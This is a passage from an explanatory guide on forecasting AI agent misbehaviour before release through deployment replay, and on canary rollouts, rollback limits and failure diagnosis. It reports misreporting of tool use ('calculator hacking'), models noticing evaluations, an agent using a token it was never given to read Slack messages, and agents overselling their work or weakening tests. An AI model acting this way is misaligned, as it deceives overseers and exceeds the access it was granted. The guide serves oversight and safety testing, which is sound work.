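In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

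### No overall gain over assuming no change

The researchers also compared replay with a much simpler forecast, that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. They had registered the hypothesis that replay would do better, but the results did not support it.

Their test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate was $p$ and the behaviour occurred in $K$ of $N$ responses, the score was

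$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big),$$

and lower scores were better. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Two behaviours were responsible, since the losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed a net gain on the other 18.

Replay came closer to the true rate than assuming no change did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It came closer for only three of the nine whose rate changed less, because assuming no change is already a strong forecast when little changes. This suggests that replay is most useful when a new model differs from the old one, but a developer can't tell in advance which behaviours will change. Replay is better used as a warning, since it predicted that lying about tools would triple, which assuming no change could not have done.

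Replay also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts for six of the nine comparable categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. With the forecasts they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

### Errors from the environment and errors from the context

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from production, or because users bring different requests to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 twice, having it continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 in one replay, as a real forecast would have to, and conversations recorded after its own release in the other. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ continues conversations recorded with model $Y$.

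| Error | Comparison in the study | Constructed refund agent, requests per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ with GPT-5.4 in production | 16 with 20 |
| Context | $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ | 17 with 16 |
| Full forecast | $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with GPT-5.4 in production | 17 with 20 |

In the environment comparison, the model and the source of the conversations are the same on both sides, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay set-up. In the context comparison, the model and set-up are the same, so the difference comes from the conversations. As ratios, the two errors multiply to give the full one:

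$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{prod}}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{prod}}}.$$

For the constructed agent, this is $17/20 = 17/16 \times 16/20$. The older disputes were slightly harder, which raised the forecast, but the replayed services failed too rarely, which lowered it. These errors partly cancelled, making the replay environment look more accurate than it was. The same can happen in real forecasts, which is a reason to calculate all three comparisons and not only the last.

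In the study, the environment contributed most to the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The context can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software that served ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. A configuration fingerprint should catch this kind of mismatch if it covers the serving software. Tools whose results change over time, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

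The context error depends on which conversations the developer samples. A long period covers more kinds of request and reduces the effect of seasons, while recent records are closer to the requests the new model will receive. The researchers used a long period but later thought that recent records might have been better. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. If the constructed shop forecast its March refunds from records that included January, it would have to allow for the extra January refunds for unwanted Christmas presents.

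### Whether models recognise a replay

To check whether replays look like tests, the researchers gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as evaluations, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replays.

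The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on production conversations were often understandable, because many of the users in those conversations were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

The detector measures what a model can tell when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during each task. The model reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of production conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of traditional test runs. On every measure of awareness, the rate for replays was within 2.6 times the production rate.

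In these replays, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A candidate model that continues another model's conversation might notice that the earlier responses don't sound like its own. Newer models also seem to recognize evaluations more often. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so replay may not explain all of the difference from them.

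An agent may suspect that it is being tested even when a replay is realistic. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that tool errors and unexpected changes to a file seem to prompt remarks about being tested in real use as well as in replays. Removing every error from a replay to make it less suspicious would therefore make it less like production.

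### Simulated tool responses

A developer can replay a chat just by generating text, but an agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files, databases and services at the time. Rebuilding that state may be impractical, and letting an untested agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In the constructed shop, replaying a month of refunds through the live payment service could pay customers twice.

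OpenAI's researchers had another language model write the response that each tool would have given. They gave this simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** If the candidate repeats a call from the original run, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any temporary failure. If the call is only similar, the simulator can adapt the result. This helps less when the candidate takes a very different route.
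- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in an isolated container, where it can execute commands that need no network and return the real output.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** Examples from other conversations show what each tool's responses usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned, without changing anything.

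The simulator was tested on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. GPT-5.5 replayed work that GPT-5.4 had done. A judge model then saw the real and simulated endings of a run in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

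GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the judge may have missed mistakes typical of its own model. The researchers also improved the instructions for both over eight rounds, so they had tuned the simulator against this judge. The figure was 42.6% in the later replays of GPT-6 Astra, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

A simulator's response can also be convincing but false. Suppose the constructed refund agent opens an order that the older version never looked at. The simulator might invent a normal-looking delivery date, and the agent would then refuse a refund that the real records supported. Comparing the agent's behaviour in replay and in production gives stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of realism. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

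The shop could give its simulator similar aids, but it should be careful with read-only access to the live order database. That database now shows refunds that the older version made after customers wrote in. The new version would see those refunds and correctly decline to pay again, so in the replay it would appear to turn down valid claims. The simulator needs a snapshot of the database from just before the original run.

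### What replay leaves unmeasured in live systems

The study measured kinds of misbehaviour. It did not compare replays with production on the number of requests, the systems contacted or the credentials used, so its median error of 1.5 times is not evidence of how well replay would forecast them. Simulated tools also limit what a replay can measure.

| Measure | What a replay can show | What depends on live systems |
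|---|---|---|
| Requests and retries | The calls the agent makes, and its response to simulated failures | How often and how slowly services fail, and retries by other software |
| Destinations | The hosts and operations that the agent names | Other hosts that a tool's own software contacts |
| Credential scope | Whether the agent tries to use authority it was not given | Whether a service would accept the credential |

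In the constructed shop, a simulated payment consists of one call and one written response. It omits the live payment tool's contact with the fraud-checking service and any retries by the payment tool or the network library.

Replay can still reveal attempts to misuse credentials. In the 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour (34 compared with 73) but more for searching for credentials. In one replay, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and, without asking permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. This is a useful warning about what the agent will try, but the tool responses were simulated, so the replay cannot establish whether the live system would have allowed it. OpenAI treats these results as an additional signal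 about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs.

OpenAI also recommends checking that replay results still predict behaviour in deployment as models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses. The constructed shop would do this by comparing its replay forecasts for requests, destinations and credentials with the canary traces.

### Privacy, new tools and rare failures

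Replay uses messages that people wrote for another purpose. OpenAI's researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts and, because of technical limits, conversations with attached files. Their estimates describe only the remaining conversations, and people who opt out or attach files may make different requests.

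Removing private details can also change what an agent does. If customers' addresses were deleted from the constructed shop, the refund agent might ask for them or look them up on an outside site, and the replay would show a problem caused by the redaction. Replacing the real addresses with invented ones that stay the same throughout each run would avoid this.

Outside researchers rarely have access to production records, so the study also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases. A company about to release its first agent also has no production records, but the study did not test whether a public collection would work for agents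 that use tools.

Old records contain few requests that depend on tools the agent did not yet have. If the new refund agent could also arrange exchanges, customers would start asking for them, but neither the sampled requests nor the database of tool responses would cover exchanges. The researchers caution that their results come from successive models in one series and are not evidence that replay works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

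Rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Even when a failure occurs in the sample, the audit still has to detect it. The researchers found that their audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was a retrospective check on one fairly common behaviour, so it is only limited evidence that the audit would detect others.

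To find more of the rare failures, the researchers suggest that future versions replay a larger share of the requests most likely to cause trouble, then weight the results by how common those requests are. The example shop could replay every recent claim above £200 and one in fifty of the rest. This would not reveal failures that depend on a new tool or on a situation no customer has yet created, so the shop would still need tests that tempt its agent to break the rules.

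## When a difference should pause a rollout

Some faults appear only when an agent works with live services and real customers, so replay cannot reveal them. Before the canary stage starts, a company therefore has to decide which differences would pause the rollout and how to respond to each. During the constructed shop's canary stage, the refund agent made four more requests per disputed refund than in staging, and it contacted an unapproved address-lookup site in three runs. The extra requests used some computing capacity, but the contacts with the lookup site call for a faster and stronger response because they may have given customers' addresses to an outsider.

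### Four ways to pause

| Response | New requests | Runs already under way | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the current share of traffic | The new version still gets its 5% | Continue as normal | Harm to customers in the canary stage |
| Remove write permissions | The agent looks things up, and staff make payments and send messages | Continue until the agent tries to pay or write, then meet a refusal | Harm from reading, such as sending an address to an outside site |
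| Return traffic to the previous version | The old version handles all of them | Continue on the new version unless someone stops them | Faults that both versions share |
| Stop all runs | Staff handle them, or customers wait | End wherever they have got to | Payments the agent has already requested |

Removing write permissions during a run has its own risk, because some agents respond to a refusal by retrying or looking for a workaround. The payment tool should therefore return a message saying that payments are off and that staff will take over the case. Engineers should also test the change with a dummy request, since some systems check permissions only at start-up.

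AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends returning traffic to a version that the team has explicitly marked as known to be good. The most recent earlier version may have been released only an hour before and never been shown to work reliably. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for the switch and advises teams to rehearse it every quarter. If the old version takes over half-finished runs, it needs a record of what the new version did, including any idempotency keys. Without that record, it could refund a customer twice.

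Stopping all runs makes sense when the fault may lie in something both versions use, such as a stolen credential. But if the constructed shop stops a run between a payment request and its confirmation, staff have to ask the payment service whether the customer got the money. A company can also pause access to a single model, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with its model for long-running tasks.

### What a rollback cannot undo

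Restoring the old software does not reverse a refund the agent has issued or unsend a message. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about any agent that acts on outside systems, and recommends planning compensating actions to make up for actions that can't be reversed. The paper includes a simulation test of its statistical method, but no test of its rollout advice on real agents.

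Suppose the constructed agent pays 12 customers £30 each, twice. The shop can ask for the extra £360 back or write it off. If the agent wrongly changed an address, the shop can restore the old one, provided it kept a copy, but it cannot recall a parcel already sent to the wrong house. A customer who was wrongly refused may have given up by the time the shop corrects the mistake.

The shop can prepare by listing every action the agent can take and the remedy for each. Actions without a remedy need a stricter control from the start, such as staff approval. The list should also include the agent's stored notes, because the old version may read what the new one wrote. Repeated actions are easier to prevent than to repair. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the bank Nubank, where every tool that takes an action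 has to be safe to call twice.

### One event or a change in a rate

An agent breaks a rule if it contacts an unapproved destination, uses authority that nobody assigned to it or keeps trying after a refusal. One confirmed event is enough to act on. An engineer can confirm it by checking the trace against a second record, such as the network log. This takes time, so software can pause the rollout at the first alert, and any stronger response can wait until the engineer has finished.

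Combining breaches with other measures in a single score can hide them. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a tool from Google and Netflix that tests each measure of a canary separately, then combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100. If the constructed shop gave unapproved contacts a weight of 10 in such a score, a canary that failed only on those would still score 90. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal system, which fails the canary if any single check fails. That suits breaches better, but the system looks only for relative changes, such as a rise of more than 5%, and its developers found that these comparisons work very badly when the normal value is zero. The shop normally has no unapproved contacts, so it needs an absolute limit for them.

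Request counts and hand-offs to staff vary from day to day, so one high value means little. The shop should act when such a measure crosses a limit fixed in advance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes abnormal patterns of tool calls among the triggers for a rollback. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* warns that limits that are too loose let bad versions through, while limits that are too tight block good ones. It advises starting from the agent's current performance and tightening the limits as its record improves. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which covers machine-learning models whose data change over time, treats rollback margins as something to test by experiment rather than set by custom. The shop could test its limits by applying them to several months of the old version's records and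 counting the alarms on days when nothing was wrong.

Some measures need to be used alongside others. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise customer satisfaction by passing difficult cases to staff and keeping the easy ones. A limit on satisfaction alone would not detect this, but a second limit on hand-offs would.

### Limits for the constructed refund agent

The limits in this table are an illustration for the constructed shop, not recommended values.

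| Measure (constructed example) | Limit | Response | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an unapproved destination | One confirmed run | Return traffic to the previous version and stop the new version's remaining runs | Security engineer on duty |
| Use of an account or token not assigned to the run | One confirmed run | Stop all runs until someone has replaced the credential | Security engineer on duty |
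| Repeated attempts after a refusal of permission | One confirmed run | Remove write permissions | Security engineer on duty |
| Duplicate refund, or refund above the price paid | One confirmed refund | Remove write permissions | Payments manager |
| Share of runs handed to staff | Odds of 20 to 1 that the new version hands over more runs than the old one | Return traffic to the previous version | Customer service manager |
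| Requests per disputed refund | 90% interval wholly more than 1 request above the staging figure, checked once after 1,000 runs | Hold the share | Lead developer |
| Response time of the order database, for either version | Median above 3 seconds for ten minutes | Return traffic to the previous version | Operations engineer |
| Runs with an incomplete trace | More than 1% in a day | Hold the share | Lead developer |

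Under these limits, the constructed canary stage would probably have ended within a day. If the three contacts with the address-lookup site were spread at random over the 1,000 runs, the first would have come after about 250 runs on average, or six hours. The extra requests would only have kept the share at 5%.

The limit on incomplete traces is there because missing records can look like good behaviour.

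### Comparing the canary with tests and with the old version

The new version's staging runs show what the shop expected of it in production. To choose a response to a difference, the shop also needs to compare the new version with the old one, which is serving other customers at the same time and so shows what production was like that day. In the constructed example, the new version makes 20 requests per disputed refund in production, compared with 16 in staging. If the old version makes 16 in production that week, the new version is probably responsible, and returning traffic to the old one would help. If the old version also makes about 20, the cause is more likely something in production that staging lacked, such as slow services. A rollback would then achieve little, and the shop should correct its tests.

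The comparison with the old version works best if the shop assigns customers to the two versions at random and keeps each customer on the same one. Kaul and Phillips recommend comparing the canary with a newly started copy of the old software, because programs can behave differently just after starting. The measures must also match, down to their labels in the monitoring system, according to Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*. Monitoring companies now sell tools for this purpose, including one that compares versions of an agent on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

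Each version needs its own figures, since an average over the whole service can hide a failing canary. In an example from Google, a canary that gets 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests raises the overall error rate by only 1 percentage point.

The two versions also affect each other when they share systems. If the new refund agent's retries slowed the order database, the old agent would slow down too, and the comparison might show no difference. Google recommends absolute limits for this reason, such as the limit on database response time in the constructed table. A failed comparison also does not prove that the canary caused the problem, which may have come from a shared system.

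The work can change during the canary stage, for example when customers return unwanted presents in January. Running both versions at once largely solves this, since both get the same mix of refunds, but a result from the first week of January may not hold in March.

### How much traffic and for how long

The hypothetical shop needs about 2,300 canary runs to detect a rise in hand-offs from 1% to 2%, which takes 2.3 days at 1,000 runs a day. Comparing the canary with the old version would reduce this to about 1,600 runs, because the old version handles 19,000 runs a day and the shop would therefore know that version's hand-off rate quite precisely.

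Published advice on canary sizes usually gives percentages and hours, which transfer poorly between companies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At 5%, the refund shop would get 1,000 to 2,000 runs in that time, too few for a comparison that needs 2,300. Nubank, which has over 100 million customers, launched each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic. At 1%, the refund shop would get 200 runs a day and need eleven and a half days to reach 2,300. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues needed about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the time programmes took to start.

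A larger share reaches the required number of runs sooner. Whether it also exposes more customers depends on how quickly the shop reacts. If detecting a fault takes $N$ runs, the new version handles $v$ runs a day, and $d$ days pass between the evidence and the pause, the number of runs exposed is

$$N + v\,d.$$

If the shop reacts immediately, $d$ is zero and the share of traffic doesn't affect the total. The shop exposes 2,300 runs whether it collects them in 2.3 days at 5% of traffic or in 14 hours at 20%, and about 23 customers are handed to staff unnecessarily. If the reaction takes a day, the totals are 3,300 runs at 5% and 6,300 at 20%. Some faults take much longer to notice, such as a wrong refund that a customer might only see on a card statement a week later. By then the new version would have handled 7,000 runs at 5% or 28,000 at 20%. A large canary therefore suits faults that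 appear in the logs at once, but a small one is better for faults that surface slowly.

Google solves this by using several stages. The first is small and relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while later stages are large enough to measure subtler changes. A company can also limit the tools the canary may use, the data it may read and the number of calls it may make, all of which *Evidence-Governed Adoption* lists. If staff at the constructed shop had to approve refunds above £50, less money would be at risk whatever share of traffic the canary handled.

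The cost of harm and the cost of delay determine how sure the shop needs to be before it pauses. Let $p$ be the chance that the new version is faulty, $H$ the net daily cost of expanding it if it is, and $D$ the daily cost of holding it back if it is sound. On average, holding is cheaper when $pH > (1-p)D$, or

$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

Suppose the new version would save the example shop £600 a day at full production. If a fault doubled the rate of hand-offs, the 200 extra hand-offs a day would bring a net cost of £1,200. The shop should hold the rollout if it thinks the chance of such a fault is above one in three. For a fault that leaked customer records at an average cost of £59,400 a day, the threshold would be 1%. This is why a single unconfirmed sign of a leak justifies a hold, while the shop can wait for more data before pausing over a few extra hand-offs.

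The chance $p$ depends partly on how often new versions turn out to be faulty, so it is not the p-value from a significance test. The formula can also give the wrong answer if a company counts only its own losses. The shop bears the cost of delay, but its customers bear much of the harm from a leak, so leaving that harm out of $H$ would make the shop too slow to pause.

### Automatic and human decisions

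Google's canary system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, too many for people to review. Kayenta automatically promotes a canary with a high score and rolls back one with a low score, and it can pass a marginal one to a person. AWS allows either an alarm or a person to start a rollback.

For an agent that handles money, there is a good case for letting software pause a rollout but requiring a person to resume it. A mistaken pause delays the rollout, while a mistaken resumption exposes customers to the fault again. A person should normally decide whether to stop all runs, because that interrupts payments, but the engineer on duty must be able to do it at night without asking for permission. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calls for both an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop.

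People are also better than automatic limits at recognising when a difference has a harmless explanation. When Nubank tested an agent that explains its products, customer satisfaction rose by 12.3 percentage points, but the share of customers who resolved their problem without staff fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in requests to the language model. An automatic limit on the share of problems resolved without staff might have triggered the withdrawal of a better agent.

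But people also override correct alarms. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which Google's engineers ignored a failed canary and released broken software. The canary system also learned what was normal from past releases, so an engineer who kept retrying a dangerous release could eventually teach it to accept the behaviour. The constructed shop could require a second person to approve any override and record the reason. It should never let software relax the limits on breaches by itself.

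A survey by the news site VentureBeat suggests that companies are becoming more cautious about automatic release (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said that they already let some changes go into production on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said this, including 32% who already allowed it.

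The two surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the fall may not reflect companies in general. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of August's 140 respondents, up from 44%, but there was also a fall within that group, from 88% to 61%. About 118 of the 140 worked for organisations that use agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The question was also about releasing changes without human review, and a company could require human approval for every release but still let software pause one.

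### False alarms and ignored alarms

A drawback of strict limits is that frequent pauses can lead staff to ignore alarms. Google warns that operators may ignore or switch off a canary process that raises too many false alarms, and Lindon and colleagues found that developers responded to false alarms by looking for faults that did not exist.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when faults are uncommon. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new versions have a serious fault, and the canary test detects 80% of those but also raises an alarm for 5% of sound versions. It would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three in four would be false. Testing 20 measures this way could add hundreds more false alarms, and staff would have good reason to stop reading them. Reducing the single test's false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 10 false alarms alongside the 16 correct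 ones.

The objection is therefore a reason to have fewer, better alarms. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, and Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good ones usually work much better than many weak ones. Their team also began explaining each failure in plain words so engineers without statistical training could judge it. Matching the response to the evidence helps too, because staff will tolerate a short hold more easily than an unnecessary rollback.

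Frequent alarms about confirmed breaches need a different response, because they are correct. If the constructed agent contacted the address-lookup site every day, the shop would have to either stop it or review and approve the site. Raising the limit to five contacts a day would only hide the problem.

### Failures that a canary stage misses

A canary stage can easily miss rare failures. If the constructed agent made a serious mistake in one run out of 10,000, the mistake would happen about twice a day at full production, but even 2,300 canary runs would probably not reveal it.

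Some failures appear only after the canary stage has ended. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. For the refund agent, this could mean waiting until the money reaches the customer's account, which may take several days. Complaints can take longer, so the shop should keep a list of the canary customers and check a month later how many have complained or received a second payment.

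Other failures depend on the hour, the day or the season. A 2.3-day canary that starts on a Monday includes no weekend, and one run in June does not cover January's returns. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet time may miss them.

There is little evidence on how many failures canary stages catch. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice, according to Google Cloud. Davidovič and Beyer report noticeably more serious incidents among groups at Google that did not use the canary system, but those groups may have differed in other ways. Neither finding comes from AI agents. The constructed shop should therefore keep its limits on breaches, duplicate payments and database load in force after the new version takes over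 all 20,000 daily runs, and keep the old version ready to restore.

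## Finding the cause and deciding to resume

After a pause, a company has to find out why its agent behaved differently in production before it can judge whether a fix will work. In the hypothetical refund shop, the engineers have two differences to explain: the four extra retries per disputed refund and the three contacts with an address-lookup site. The agent's old version is serving all customers again, so they have time to investigate.

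### The order of work

The cheapest checks come first, because any of them may show that the agent's behaviour never changed.

1. Preserve the evidence. The shop copies the traces, the network and identity logs, the exact configuration of both environments, and the databases as the agent found them. Logging systems often delete old records, and a rollback may overwrite the configuration that caused the trouble.
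2. Confirm that the recording is sound. The engineers compare a sample of traces with the payment service's own log. The counts agree, so the extra requests are real.
3. Compare configurations. The fingerprints differ in one component. For the canary stage, someone had added a sentence to the description of the payment tool, telling the agent to make sure that every refund goes through.
4. Reweight the tasks. This leaves four extra requests per disputed refund, all of them retries.
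5. Read the divergent runs beside ordinary ones.
6. Re-run the agent with one thing changed.

### Reading runs side by side

In the constructed example, the shop's engineers pair each of 20 disputed canary runs that had many retries with one that had few, from the same day and for a similar amount. They read each pair until the two runs diverge. The payment service had rejected a call with the message "too many requests" in 17 of the 20 high-retry runs and 2 of the low-retry runs. Many runs in both groups begin with an angry customer, which an engineer who read only the high-retry runs could easily have mistaken for the cause.

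A language model can read far more traces than a person can. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used one to classify 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that also makes software for analysing traces. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own work. The model was used to detect "overselling", which is telling the user that work is more complete or better verified than the record supports, and "monitor evasion", which is weakening tests or reviews without permission. Zhang's team tested the model's instructions on 100 sessions, checked the cases it classified as severe, and rewrote the instructions. They then used a second model to generate arguments against each severe classification.

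| Share of sessions | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These rates don't show why the agents misbehaved. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit code review rules, giving the agent more to break. Transluce also warns against using the data to compare models, since people gave them different tasks. A fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model. The judge had particular trouble with omissions, because confirming that an agent never did something requires checking the whole transcript.

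Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one cannot tell from reading a finished trace whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. At the constructed shop, the rejections may have caused the retries, or the new sentence in the tool description may have made the agent retry faster after any failure, and those retries caused most of the rejections. The traces could look much the same in both cases.

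### Crossed re-runs

In a crossed re-run, engineers run the same tasks under every combination of the suspected factors. In the constructed shop example, these factors are the configuration and the environment, so the engineers run the same 200 disputed refunds under all four combinations. The production-like environment uses stand-in services, so no run can pay a real customer. These services have the same response times, failure rates and request limits that the engineers found in production.

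| Mean retries per disputed refund (constructed) | Staging environment | Production-like environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staging configuration | 1 | 5 |
| Production configuration | 1 | 5 |

Changing only the environment adds four retries under either configuration, while changing only the configuration adds none in either environment. The environment therefore causes the extra retries, and the new sentence in the tool description is harmless here.

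The two environments still differ in many ways, so the engineers reverse the differences one at a time. Speeding up responses leaves the average at five retries, but removing the payment service's request limit lowers it to one. The live service accepts only two requests a minute about any one order. A disputed refund often needs more, because the agent checks for earlier refunds before it pays. A simple refund needs only one, which explains why simple refunds showed no gap. The old version also made about 20 requests per disputed refund that week, which supports this explanation.

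The results could have shown an interaction instead, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other.

| Mean retries if the factors interacted (constructed) | Staging environment | Production-like environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staging configuration | 1 | 1 |
| Production configuration | 1 | 5 |

In this case the new sentence would do no harm until the agent met the request limit, and the limit would do no harm without the sentence. If $\bar y_{ce}$ is the mean for configuration $c$ and environment $e$, with $s$ for staging and $p$ for production, the size of the interaction is

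$$I = \bar y_{pp} - \bar y_{ps} - \bar y_{sp} + \bar y_{ss}.$$

It is $5 - 1 - 5 + 1 = 0$ in the first table and $5 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 4$ in the second. With an interaction like the one in the second table, the shop could fix the problem by changing either factor.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five parts of a coding agent's set-up on scientific tasks and found an interaction between them. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Someone who had tested longer time limits only on an agent with a small model and little information would have concluded that time hardly mattered.

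Wiedmann and colleagues ran all 432 combinations of their settings, which few companies could do during a pause. Even seven components with two versions each make $2^7 = 128$ combinations. A shorter plan is to start from the staging set-up and switch each component to its production version on its own, then start from the production set-up and switch each one back. For seven components, this takes 16 combinations, including the two original set-ups. Both directions are necessary. If a fault needs two components together, single changes from the staging side will not produce it, but switching back either component from the production side will remove it. If either component alone is enough to cause the fault, only the changes from the staging side will reveal this. The plan can still miss faults that depend on more complicated interactions.

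Several causes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

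Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. Engineers measured the effect of the instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. According to Anthropic, the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so this fault was also an interaction.

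### Why one re-run is not enough

In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which up to 26% of comparisons between single scores from two identical systems showed apparently significant differences.

The constructed shop needs about 104 disputed runs in each group to detect a gap of four requests. An interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance, so detecting one of the same size takes about 208 runs in each of the four combinations. The shop's 200 runs should be enough, because using the same refunds every time removes some of the variation. Detecting small effects takes far more data. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that a two-point change in success rate takes about nine passes through their 500 tasks for each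 agent, and a one-point change takes 36.

Chance can also make a useless repair look effective, because a failed run may succeed when the agent simply tries again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock. After a failure, another model chose one step and proposed a different action. Software restored the state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. It then did the same with the agent's original action. The score for a repair is

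$$\text{success rate after the new action} - \text{success rate after the original action}.$$

If an agent succeeded in 60% of attempts after the repair and 40% after the placebo, the repair would score 20 points. Of 124 clean failures in the simulation, only 78 were systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three attempts. The final test used 62 cases in which the agent rarely succeeded on a plain re-run. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, and there were five failures that no model could repair. A good score also doesn't prove that a model found the original mistake, since a late correction can make a run succeed even if it went wrong much earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a method for dividing responsibility among several steps, but tests it only on synthetic cases.

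A re-run must also start from an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment, restored each one several times and continued with a fixed script. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number stream that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final outcomes had matched even before this correction, so comparing only those would not have revealed the error. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such an error would change an agent's behaviour.

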